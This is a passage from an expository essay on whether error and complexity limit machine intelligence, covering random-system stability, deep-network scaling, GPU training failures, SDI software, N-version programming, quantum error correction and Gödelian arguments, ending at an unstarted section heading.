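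In a system of 100 variables with a connectance of 10% and a typical strength of 0.25, each variable receives about ten effects. The system is stable because 0.25 × √10 is 0.79, which is below 1. With 400 variables and the same connectance and strength, each variable receives about 40 effects, and 0.25 × √40 is 1.58, so the system is unstable. To make it stable, a designer would have to reduce the typical strength below 0.16.

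The formula also fits Gardner's small systems fairly well. Their average damping rate was 0.55 and their typical connection strength was about 0.58, so the formula allows about 0.9 connections per variable. With ten variables, about 91% of the possible connections would have to be missing, compared with the 85% or so that Gardner found. He had guessed that this share might level off at about 90% in larger systems. By May's formula it keeps rising, because the number of connections allowed per variable stays the same as the system grows.

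The limit depends on nC, the number of effects on each part, and not on size alone, so a large machine can still be stable. If every part receives effects from 10,000 others, σ must stay below 0.01, whether the machine has a million parts or ten billion. In this model, growth makes a network unstable only if each part also gains connections without weakening them enough to compensate.

May's result was about random systems, and he used it to challenge a specific view in ecology. Thorne traces that view to ecologists such as Robert MacArthur, who argued in 1955 that a food web is more stable if energy can take more alternative paths through it. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), May offered his model as a counterexample and urged ecologists to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real ecosystems stable. A counterexample shows that complexity does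 not guarantee stability, which is much weaker than showing that complexity prevents it. Some writers nevertheless took the result further, including Chadwick (1977), who suggested in *The Limits of the Plannable* that the same considerations must apply to attempts to plan and control societies and economies.

### Searching for a stable arrangement

Ashby took his figures to mean that a brain had to search for stability, not that a stable brain was impossible. He described a machine that changes its own connections whenever an important variable goes outside its limits, and keeps doing so until it reaches a stable organisation. He called this an ultrastable system.

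Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, from four units. Each had a magnet that moved in response to currents from all four. If a magnet moved too far, it triggered a switch that changed the connections. The switches could move only every two or three seconds, to allow time to see whether each arrangement worked. In one recorded run, three arrangements failed before the homeostat found a stable one.

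A brain would need only a few dozen switches to have enough arrangements to try. A set of n two-way switches has 2^n arrangements, so with 35 switches a person could try ten arrangements a second, without stopping, for 70 years and never repeat one. But perhaps almost none of these arrangements are stable.

Ashby estimated how long a search would take if each variable had a probability p of becoming stable in any second. If all N variables must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/p^N seconds. If each variable finds a stable setting and keeps it while the next one searches, the average total is N/p seconds. If they all search independently at the same time, each takes 1/p seconds on average. The table shows the results for 1,000 variables when p is 1/2.

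| How the variables search | Average time until all are stable |
|---|---|
| All must succeed in the same second | 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another | 33 minutes |
| All at the same time, independently | about 11 seconds |

Ashby printed about eight minutes for the sequential search and about half a second for the independent one, but his formulas give 33 minutes and two seconds respectively. The table gives 11 seconds for the independent search to allow for the slowest of the 1,000 variables. These corrections hardly matter compared with the time in the first row. He concluded that if people were like large homeostats, waiting for one arrangement to provide all their adult abilities at once, "we would wait for ever".

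The homeostat also usually lost its adaptation to an old environment when it adapted to a new one, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. Separate subsystems solve this problem too, because one can change while the others keep their adaptations.

However, completely separate subsystems could not coordinate a body. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver who can just about steer but swerves towards the pavement when trying to change gear. With practice, changing gear stops affecting the steering, although the driver still needs both to get anywhere. Ashby proposed that many variables in the brain stay constant much of the time and pass on no changes while they do, so subsystems are connected only some of the time.

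His search times apply only to subsystems that never interact, so they are the best case. His own examples show that stable subsystems may become unstable when connected. He explained why a brain would need partly independent subsystems, but he did not establish how strongly they could interact.

### Structure

May also used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two ways of arranging 12 species. If each pair had a 15% chance of interacting, almost no random community was stable. If the species formed three separate subsystems of four, with a 45% chance of interaction inside each, 35% of the communities were stable.

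The value of nC is 1.8 in both cases, so May's formula predicts no advantage for the blocks. They do better because small systems have no sharp threshold. A block of four has about a 70% chance of being stable, so the chance that three blocks are all stable is about 35%. With 100 blocks, that chance would be less than one in 10^15. But a designer who tested each block and discarded the unstable ones would need only about 143 attempts to collect 100 stable ones. Separate blocks make this selection practical, which helps far more than the division into blocks does by itself.

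Thorne reviews another departure from randomness. When a predator eats prey, the prey helps the predator and the predator harms the prey, so the two effects have opposite signs. In 2012 Stefano Allesina and Si Tang included this in May's formula as a correlation, ρ, between the two effects in each pair. The condition for stability becomes

σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1

The unstable system of 400 variables had a value of 1.58. With a correlation of −0.5, its value would be 0.79, so it would be stable. With a correlation of −0.9, there would still be a limit on the number of connections per variable, but it would be 100 times as high as in the random case.

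The limit disappears when the connections form perfectly balanced pairs, so that whenever one variable pushes another up, the second pushes the first down with equal strength. Thorne measures the total disturbance by adding up the squares of all the variables. The two effects in each pair cancel in the change to this total, leaving only the damping, which reduces it. Such a system is stable at any size and any connection strength. If the balance is imperfect, the system remains stable as long as the largest eigenvalue of the leftover imbalances is smaller than the weakest damping rate.

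Differences in how quickly parts respond to a disturbance can also help keep a system stable. May's formula assumes that every part responds at the same rate, which is unlikely in a real system. Ecosystems, banks and nervous systems all contain fast and slow parts, and *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) attributes the stability of some very complex random systems to this variation.

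Balance in a nervous system comes largely from inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire. Wiener had noted that activity in a loop of neurons tends either to die away or to spread. Some authors thought it paradoxical that a highly connected brain could sustain moderate activity. Griffith (1963), in *On the Stability of Brain-Like Structures*, showed that either inhibitory connections or a large-scale structure makes this possible. *Stability constraints on large-scale structural brain networks* gives a more exact condition for one model. If all connections are excitatory, the network is stable only when the largest eigenvalue of its connection matrix is below 1, but inhibition allows stability beyond that limit.

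A working brain also has to do more than return to rest. In *Achieving stable dynamics in neural circuits*, Kozachkov, Lundqvist and colleagues (2020) used a definition of stability that allows for ongoing activity. They called a network stable if two copies of it that start in different states and receive the same input converge to the same activity. Kozachkov (2023) derived conditions on connections and learning rules that guarantee this for networks built out of smaller networks. Ashby's proposal lacked this kind of result, although proving that a model satisfies the conditions does not show that a brain does.

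### Random and deep neural networks

In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers found a threshold like May's in a model of a neural network. Each of the n neurons affected every other with a random strength of typical size g/√n, and each neuron's output levelled off at a maximum. In a very large network, activity died out if g was below 1. If g was above 1, activity became chaotic, never settling, and tiny differences between starting states grew.

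The typical connection strength σ here is g/√n, so g is the same as May's σ√n for a fully connected system. But the activity of these networks could not grow without limit, because each neuron had a maximum output. In 2009 David Sussillo and Larry Abbott showed that chaos need not prevent useful work, by training initially chaotic networks to produce chosen patterns reliably. A designer can also keep g the same as the number of neurons grows by making each connection weaker in proportion to √n.

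Modern AI systems use deep networks, in which a signal passes through many layers of artificial neurons. If each neuron has n inputs and the connection strengths, or weights, have a typical size of σ, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by roughly σ√n. To keep the signal the same size with 1,000 inputs, σ should be about 0.032. If σ is 1% too large, the signal grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 layers, and if it is 1% too small, the signal shrinks to about 1/23,000 of its original size. Training sends corrections backwards through the same weights, so the corrections also explode or fade, and the early layers fail to learn.

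Engineers prevent this partly through initialisation, the choice of weights before training starts. Many artificial neurons output zero for negative signals, which loses about half of the signal's mean square. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues therefore proposed doubling the mean square of the weights. Training changes the weights, so good initial values are not always enough. Normalisation rescales the signals at each layer to a standard average and spread throughout training, which stops small errors of scale from building up. It works somewhat like Turing's circuit for restoring pulses in the ACE's memory.

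These methods did not solve every problem of depth. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 56-layer network with normalisation learned its training examples less well than a 20-layer one. They then let each layer add a change to its input instead of replacing it, and trained networks of 152 layers and one of more than 1,000. If 1,000 layers each add an independent change about 3% as large as the signal, the signal grows by only about 65%. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained a network of 10,000 layers using careful initialisation alone.

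These networks are direct evidence against the claim that a long chain of connected operations must become unstable. Such a chain usually does become unstable when its weights are badly scaled, but engineers found several ways to scale them well. Stable signals do not guarantee correct answers, however, and language models can still become incoherent over long tasks.

Large networks wired at random are unstable unless their connections become weaker or fewer as the network grows. That would support the reliability argument only if human-level machines had to be wired at random. An engineer can design a perfectly balanced network with any number of parts, and every such network is stable, though random wiring would almost never produce one. A critic would have to show that every wiring capable of human-level work is unstable, and the human brain is a counterexample. The brain's stability has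 limits, as epileptic seizures show, but most people never have one.

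## Circuits, defence software and quantum computers, 1950s to 2026

Since the 1950s, critics have predicted that unreliability would hold back electronic circuits, missile-defence software and quantum computers. These predictions are easier to check than one about human-level machines, because engineers have built the circuits and are now building the quantum computers. The prediction about defence software is harder to check than the other two, because the United States never finished the software.

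### Lusser's rule and the tyranny of numbers

Robert Lusser, a German engineer who had helped design the V-1 flying bomb, gave his name to a rule about systems that need every part to work. If the parts fail independently, the reliability of the system is the product of theirs:

system reliability = r₁ × r₂ × ... × r_N

A system that needs three parts with reliabilities of 90%, 95% and 99% works 84.6% of the time (the product of the three), which is less often than its least reliable part. When all the parts are equally reliable, this product reduces to the formula for independent errors in the first section. A missile with 400 essential parts, each 99% reliable, would work on fewer than one flight in 50.

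Transistors began to replace valves in the 1950s. They were smaller and lasted longer, but workers still had to solder them together by hand. In June 1958, Jack Morton, a vice-president of Bell Labs, wrote an article for the transistor's tenth anniversary. He said engineers knew in principle how to extend people's "visual, tactile, and mental abilities" with electronics, but such systems suffered from "the tyranny of numbers" because they needed too many separate parts and connections. Better transistors alone would not have solved this problem. If a machine had 100,000 parts with three joints each, and one joint in 10,000 was bad, it would leave the factory with about 30 faults even if every transistor worked.

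The solution was to stop making the connections one at a time. In 1949 Werner Jacobi had patented an amplifier with several transistors on one piece of semiconductor, and in 1952 Geoffrey Dummer proposed building standard components into a single crystal. Industry could not yet use these ideas. American engineers solved the remaining problems from 1958 onwards. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments formed all the parts of a circuit from one piece of semiconductor. Kurt Lehovec of Sprague Electric found a way to insulate neighbouring parts, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild joined them with metal lines laid down on the surface. The result was close to the printed valves that McCulloch had hoped for in 1949.

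Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its Blackwell chips of 2024 have 208 billion. The largest processor, which Cerebras makes from an entire wafer of silicon, has 4 trillion. Some of these transistors are always defective, so Cerebras includes spare processing cores and routes signals around the bad ones. Lusser's rule applies to these chips as it did to missiles, but the failure rate of each part and connection has fallen about as fast as their number has risen.

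### Failures in AI training runs

Companies train large language models on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation). The GPUs usually work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all. *MCCL*, a 2026 paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average.

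Meta's training run for Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, became the standard example. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of them. Yet the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Those GPUs contained about 1.3 quadrillion transistors, some 70 billion times as many as ENIAC had valves, but the cluster stopped only about 16 times as often. GPU failures caused 30% of the interruptions, a rate of one per 1.5 trillion years of combined transistor service, compared with one per 99 years or so of combined service for ENIAC's valves. This comparison slightly overstates the transistors' reliability, because modern chips correct some of their own errors, which aren't counted as failures.

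The run survived by a method similar to the one ENIAC's operators used. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. When a GPU fails, the cluster stops, replaces the faulty machine with a spare and resumes from the last checkpoint. Many failures don't require a spare. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it fixed 73%.

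Newer runs have lost less time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, so the newer run stopped only slightly more often on a cluster twice the size. ByteDance achieved 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

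This method becomes inefficient at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes and the time to restart the whole cluster at 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training. With the same restart time and failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 180,000 GPUs would fail every 10 minutes and have no time to train.

Meta's engineers responded by dividing the cluster into groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group loads a recent checkpoint from them and catches up by joining the next exchange of results with a contribution of zero. In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3. Experiments on 256 GPUs showed no significant loss in model quality.

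| Meta training run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Useful training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3 hours | over 90% |
| Later run | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Whole cluster restarts | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| One group restarts | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

The 18-minute interval is shorter than Lusser's rule would predict. The rule gives about 50 minutes if the servers in the largest cluster also held eight GPUs and failed as often as those in the 32,000-GPU run. Either failures per server rose with the size of the cluster or the clusters differed in some other way. A rise would slightly support the reliability argument, because the theorems about noisy gates assume that a part's error rate does not depend on the size of the machine.

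Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong number and training continues, is harder to notice than a failure that stops the run. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and cites Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two during Gemini training. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, but some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million. To find unreliable servers, Meta's engineers run the same training steps on many of them, with settings that should make the results identical, and look for any server whose results differ. Wiener had described computers that checked each other in much the same way.

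### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), would have needed software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, all within minutes. David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' experience of software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on its computing. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system.

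Parnas began by contrasting software with most other engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge has a small effect, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer what happens between them. A program may handle one input correctly and fail completely on the next. Computer chips also switch between discrete states, but they consist largely of repeated small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has much less repetition and far more states. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10^30 combinations, and testing a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years.

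Ordinary software also has too many states to test, but Parnas agreed that much of it was reliable enough to use. He explained that programming is "a trial and error craft", in which programmers expect to make mistakes and correct them as testers and users find them. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to fix faults, and soldiers in Vietnam wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Programmers could not correct a missile defence this way, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions and the war might be over in about an hour. In the formula from the first section, c would be close to zero for any error that appeared only in battle.

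Redundancy did not reassure him. He had seen "fail-soft" software, which keeps working after some parts fail, succeed only under four conditions: engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. A nuclear attack would violate all four, especially since the attacker would be trying to cause failures.

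He also did not expect mathematical proof to help. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI had no specification to prove a program against. He was dismissive too of the AI of the time, in which programmers added a new rule whenever an old one failed. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He was criticising a method of programming, and did not argue that a machine could never match human abilities.

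The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied in notes titled *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex program from being verified. He was right in principle, and it has since become practical to verify larger programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof of an operating system's core, which had about 8,700 lines of code. Parnas's point about specifications still holds, because proving that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right.

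The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* concluded that the software was feasible with technology that engineers could develop "within the next several years". The group accepted much of Parnas's case, including that only a war could test the system at full scale. It also considered the limits on software complexity and reliability fairly inflexible, so it recommended designing a system that needed less complicated software.

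The panel criticised defence contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as a minor addition. The contractors' designs relied on close central coordination, but the panel preferred groups of satellites that could act mostly on their own. It found that tight coordination, for example to stop two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20%. If the groups were independent, engineers could test one and estimate how all of them would perform together. The panel compared this with offensive missiles. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

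This is a good answer to the worry about accumulating errors, because it replaces one long chain with many short ones. It is less convincing on common-cause failures, because the groups would probably have run the same programs. If each of three layers of defence stops 80% of the warheads that reach it, and the layers fail independently, 8 warheads in 1,000 get through. But all 1,000 get through if the layers share a fault that disables them only in a real attack, and testing each layer separately would not reveal that fault.

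The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas judged the system by Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete, and asked whether anyone could trust it to do that. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made an attacker less certain of success. A defence that stopped half the warheads might therefore meet the panel's standard but not Parnas's.

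In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI*, a report for Congress, examined the software again. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, it found a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure, which the foundation disputed. A 1992 audit, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, found that officials had still not settled the system's design. The Cold War ended and the government never built the full system. It later deployed a much smaller system to defend against a handful of missiles, and that system has hit its target in a little over half of its tests.

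So neither side got the test that would have settled the matter. Parnas made a strong case against trusting a system that must work the first time, without rehearsal, against an enemy who wants it to fail. Most human work doesn't have to meet those conditions. A machine doing a bookkeeper's job, for example, can practise on old accounts, and somebody can correct its mistakes before the next month.

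### Programs that fail together

Voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy of a program shares, so in 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed voting among different programs, a method called N-version programming. Several teams write programs for the same task without consulting one another, and the computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, voting should work as well as it does for hardware.

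Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985). A journal published their results in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each meant to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment, and then ran on the same million inputs.

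The programs were individually very reliable, but they often failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would fail on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255. Knight and Leveson concluded that designers should use N-version programming with care and allow for dependent errors when they estimate its reliability. Their result does not show that voting is useless.

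Designers can't easily test how independent their own programs are, either. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the most critical software must fail so rarely that no experiment could measure the rate. To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, somebody would have to run it for at least about a billion hours, or 114,000 years on one computer. It is just as hard to measure how often two such programs fail together.

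Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 made no mistakes. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

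Many of these shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Under the specification, each program must test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, for example when the points lie almost in a straight line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages, so using different suppliers and tools did not make the programs independent.

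Voting still cut the average failure rate by two-thirds. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. If the programs' failures had been independent rather than correlated, the average for groups of three would have been less than one per million.

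### The quantum noise dispute

Of the three disputes, the quantum one is closest to the reliability argument, because the critics claimed that noise would make any sufficiently large machine fail. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. It also relies on entanglement, which links the states of many qubits so that nobody can describe them separately. Heat, vibration and stray fields easily disturb these states.

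Interest in quantum computers rose in 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers that would break widely used codes. *What is our Mundus Computationalis?* recounts that the physicist William Unruh soon showed that noise would swamp a direct implementation of the method. In 1996 the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued that building a large quantum computer would be a nightmare for experimenters. If each operation has an error rate of one in 1,000, an uncorrected calculation has only an even chance of completing about 690 operations without an error, and useful calculations may need billions.

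Ordinary redundancy did not seem able to protect qubits from errors. No one can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. A qubit can also drift slightly instead of flipping, and small drifts might add up, as distortion did in the simple amplifier that Turing rejected for the ACE.

Shor and others answered these objections from 1995 onwards with error-correcting codes. The simplest spreads one qubit's information over three qubits that should always agree. The machine checks whether the first agrees with the second, and the second with the third, without measuring any qubit on its own. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has flipped. If only the second check fails, the third qubit has flipped, and if both fail, the second has. The checks reveal the error but not the stored information. They also turn a slight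 drift into either no error or a complete flip, which the machine can reverse. A full code needs more qubits because it must also correct a type of error that ordinary bits don't have.

These checks can also go wrong, as von Neumann's restoring organs could. The threshold theorem of 1996 showed that error correction still works if the parts are good enough. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) states that if every type of component has an error rate below a fixed threshold, arbitrarily long calculations can be made as reliable as desired. Unruh is said to have given up his scepticism after this result.

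For many codes, the error rate of the protected information, called a logical qubit, follows an approximate formula:

logical error rate ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code distance, which measures the code's redundancy. Codes with distances of 3, 5 and 7 can correct one, two and three errors. Each increase of two in the distance divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, which researchers call the suppression factor. If p is a tenth of the threshold, each step reduces the logical error rate to a tenth of what it was. If p is twice the threshold, each step doubles the logical error rate, and *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes encoding as self-defeating in that case.

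The threshold depends on the design. When qubits could interact only with their neighbours, early methods tolerated an error rate of about 0.001% at most. The surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, raised this to about 0.75%. Engineers got close to the threshold partly because this code tolerated more errors, and partly because they improved their qubits.

### Kalai's objection and the experiments

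The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts the threshold theorem but doubts that its assumptions hold in nature. QuEra's *Quantum Skepticism, Noise, and the Limits of Scalable Quantum Computing* (2026) summarises his conjecture that entangled qubits may suffer correlated errors. If entanglement makes qubits fail together, large groups of simultaneous errors will become more common as codes grow, and adding qubits will eventually stop helping. He also argues from complexity theory that small noisy devices cannot outperform ordinary computers.

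Kalai's conjecture would give a physical reason why errors must grow with complexity, which the general reliability argument lacks. But he has not shown that such noise exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds Kalai's noise models physically implausible, and suspects that Kalai assumes quantum computing is impossible and then looks for noise that would make it so. That suspicion may be unfair, and experiments can test the conjecture's predictions whatever Kalai's motives.

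*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported the first clear demonstration that enlarging a surface code could reduce errors at the predicted rate. Each step in distance divided the error rate by 2.14. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. It preserved information for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

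To look for correlated errors, they then ran 20 billion cycles of a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error, over about five and a half hours. The error rate fell steeply as the code distance increased to about 15, but after that extra qubits helped less and less, and the rate levelled off at about one in 10^10 cycles. Six bursts of errors, about one an hour, caused this limit. Each burst affected roughly 30 neighbouring qubits, and their origin was unknown.

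The hourly bursts may have an ordinary cause, although they resemble the correlated noise that Kalai predicted. Google's earlier devices had a different kind of burst about every 10 seconds, which limited the error rate to about one in a million. The researchers attributed those bursts to high-energy impacts, and redesigning part of the chip largely eliminated them. Still, the hourly bursts show that correlated errors can set a limit that redundancy does not remove, at least until engineers find their source.

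Other groups have since passed the threshold with different hardware. *A potential quantum leap* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) described a system of 448 atoms that combined the main elements of error-corrected computing, although the study's lead author said that building a machine with millions of qubits still posed many technical challenges. IBM (2026) announced in July that it had run a calculation on 70 logical qubits with error rates a tenth of those of the physical qubits.

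The best result so far came in October 2026 from the company Quantinuum, whose Helios computer uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured a suppression factor of about 12. The table compares their distance-7 code with Google's. The last two rows are estimates from the published rates, and the final row also assumes that each code keeps improving at the same rate as it grows.

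| | Google, 2024 | Quantinuum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 101 | 73 |
| Error rate per cycle | 0.143% | 0.0005% |
| Suppression factor | 2.14 | 12 |
| Cycles until an error is as likely as not | about 480 | about 140,000 |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit for one error in 10^10 cycles | about 5,200 | about 430 |

Lavasani and colleagues found that errors in one cycle correlated only with errors in the same or neighbouring cycles. This is evidence against persistent correlated noise in a code of this size. But the distance-7 experiment covered only about 580,000 cycles, far too few to expect a burst as rare as those Google observed, which occurred once in three billion cycles.

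The error rate for distance 7 is also based on only three failures in 29,000 runs. Going from distance 3 to distance 5 cut the error rate about 14-fold, and going from 5 to 7 cut it about 8-fold. Kalai's conjecture would predict a smaller second reduction like this, but with so few failures, the true figure could easily be 12-fold.

Storing information is easier than computing with it. Logical operations on two qubits at distance 5 had an error rate of about seven in 100,000, and Helios has too few qubits to try them at distance 7. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) quotes the physicist Steven Flammia, who called the result impressive but said it was not yet clear whether error rates would stay as low in more complex operations. Known useful applications need around 100 logical qubits. Quantinuum estimates that about 30,000 physical qubits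 would provide that many, with an error rate of one in a trillion. If correlated errors prevent a machine of that size from reaching this rate, and engineers can't trace them to an ordinary fault, Kalai's case will be much stronger.

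## Other claims that machine intelligence is impossible, 1961 to 2026

Since 1961, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have given several other arguments that machines could never match people. Many of these also depend on error or complexity, so how well they have held up helps in judging the reliability argument.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules, and it is consistent if it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel constructed a formula that in effect means "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, so the formula is true.

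Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the formula is true.
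4. Therefore no machine can do everything a mind can do.

Adding the Gödel formula to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has its own Gödel formula. Lucas argued that the same is true of a machine that keeps adding Gödel formulas automatically.

An obvious reply is that people make mistakes. Turing had defended fallible machines in 1947, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He concluded that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to the theorem.

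This is a good answer if all the machine's mistakes are malfunctions. But a language model can produce false and contradictory statements about arithmetic while its hardware carries out every instruction correctly. The model does not then assert everything, because it does not draw every consequence of what it has written. To apply Gödel's theorem, Lucas would first have to separate the model's settled conclusions from its mistakes and describe them as a consistent formal system, and nobody knows how to do that.

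The philosopher Panu Raatikainen thinks the main weakness is in step 3. Gödel's proof shows only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, so a person must know the system is consistent to know that the formula is true. In *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Raatikainen points out how hard this can be. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Adding it to a simple theory of arithmetic as an axiom gives a consistent theory if the conjecture is true. If it is false, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, because it can prove that some particular number breaks the conjecture. Anyone who could always recognise a consistent theory could therefore have settled the conjecture, which was already more than 200 years old when Lucas wrote.

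The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes further objections. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, but everybody else can see that it is true. By Lucas's own reasoning, his mind would differ in kind from theirs. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that the formal system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anybody to find its Gödel formula.

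Under Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system also cannot prove a formula expressing its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that arithmetic can nevertheless prove itself consistent, and that this defeats Lucas's argument. He gives a procedure for proving that any given derivation does not end in a contradiction, and arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. Arithmetic still cannot prove the single formula that Gödel used, so logicians may disagree about whether Artemov has proved what that formula expresses. The other objections to Lucas do not depend on the answer.

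The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument from Gödel's theorems in 1989, but many leading logicians reject it. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not rule out that minds are machines.

Even if Lucas were right, the machine in his argument would fail only on a question he called "niggling, even trivial". He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and he agreed that machines could outdo people at many things. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex system of valves and relays might get the Gödel question right. He wrote that its builders would then have created a mind, and that it would no longer count as a machine. His conclusion is therefore partly about what to call such a system, and does not rule out building one.

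### Accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) made the role of error in this argument explicit in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call an AI system accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain, and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They proved that no system can have all three properties.

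Suppose an AI system, A, judges whether programs always finish. Somebody writes a program, G, that asks A about G itself. If A answers that G always finishes, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer or abstains, G stops at once. An accurate A cannot give the first answer, because it would be false, so G always finishes. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never give the correct answer. (This version assumes that A always replies eventually, but the full proof does not.)

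If A abstains, it stays accurate but does not solve the problem. Longer reasoning does not help either, because G does the opposite of whatever A concludes. A second AI system that trusted A could give the right answer, but someone could write another program to defeat that system. A person in A's position would have the same difficulty.

The theorem is sound, but its definition of human-level reasoning is much stricter than performing about as well as people. The theorem rules out a machine that its users know to be infallible and that can also solve every problem they can, but it doesn't rule out one that sometimes errs, as people do.

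### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

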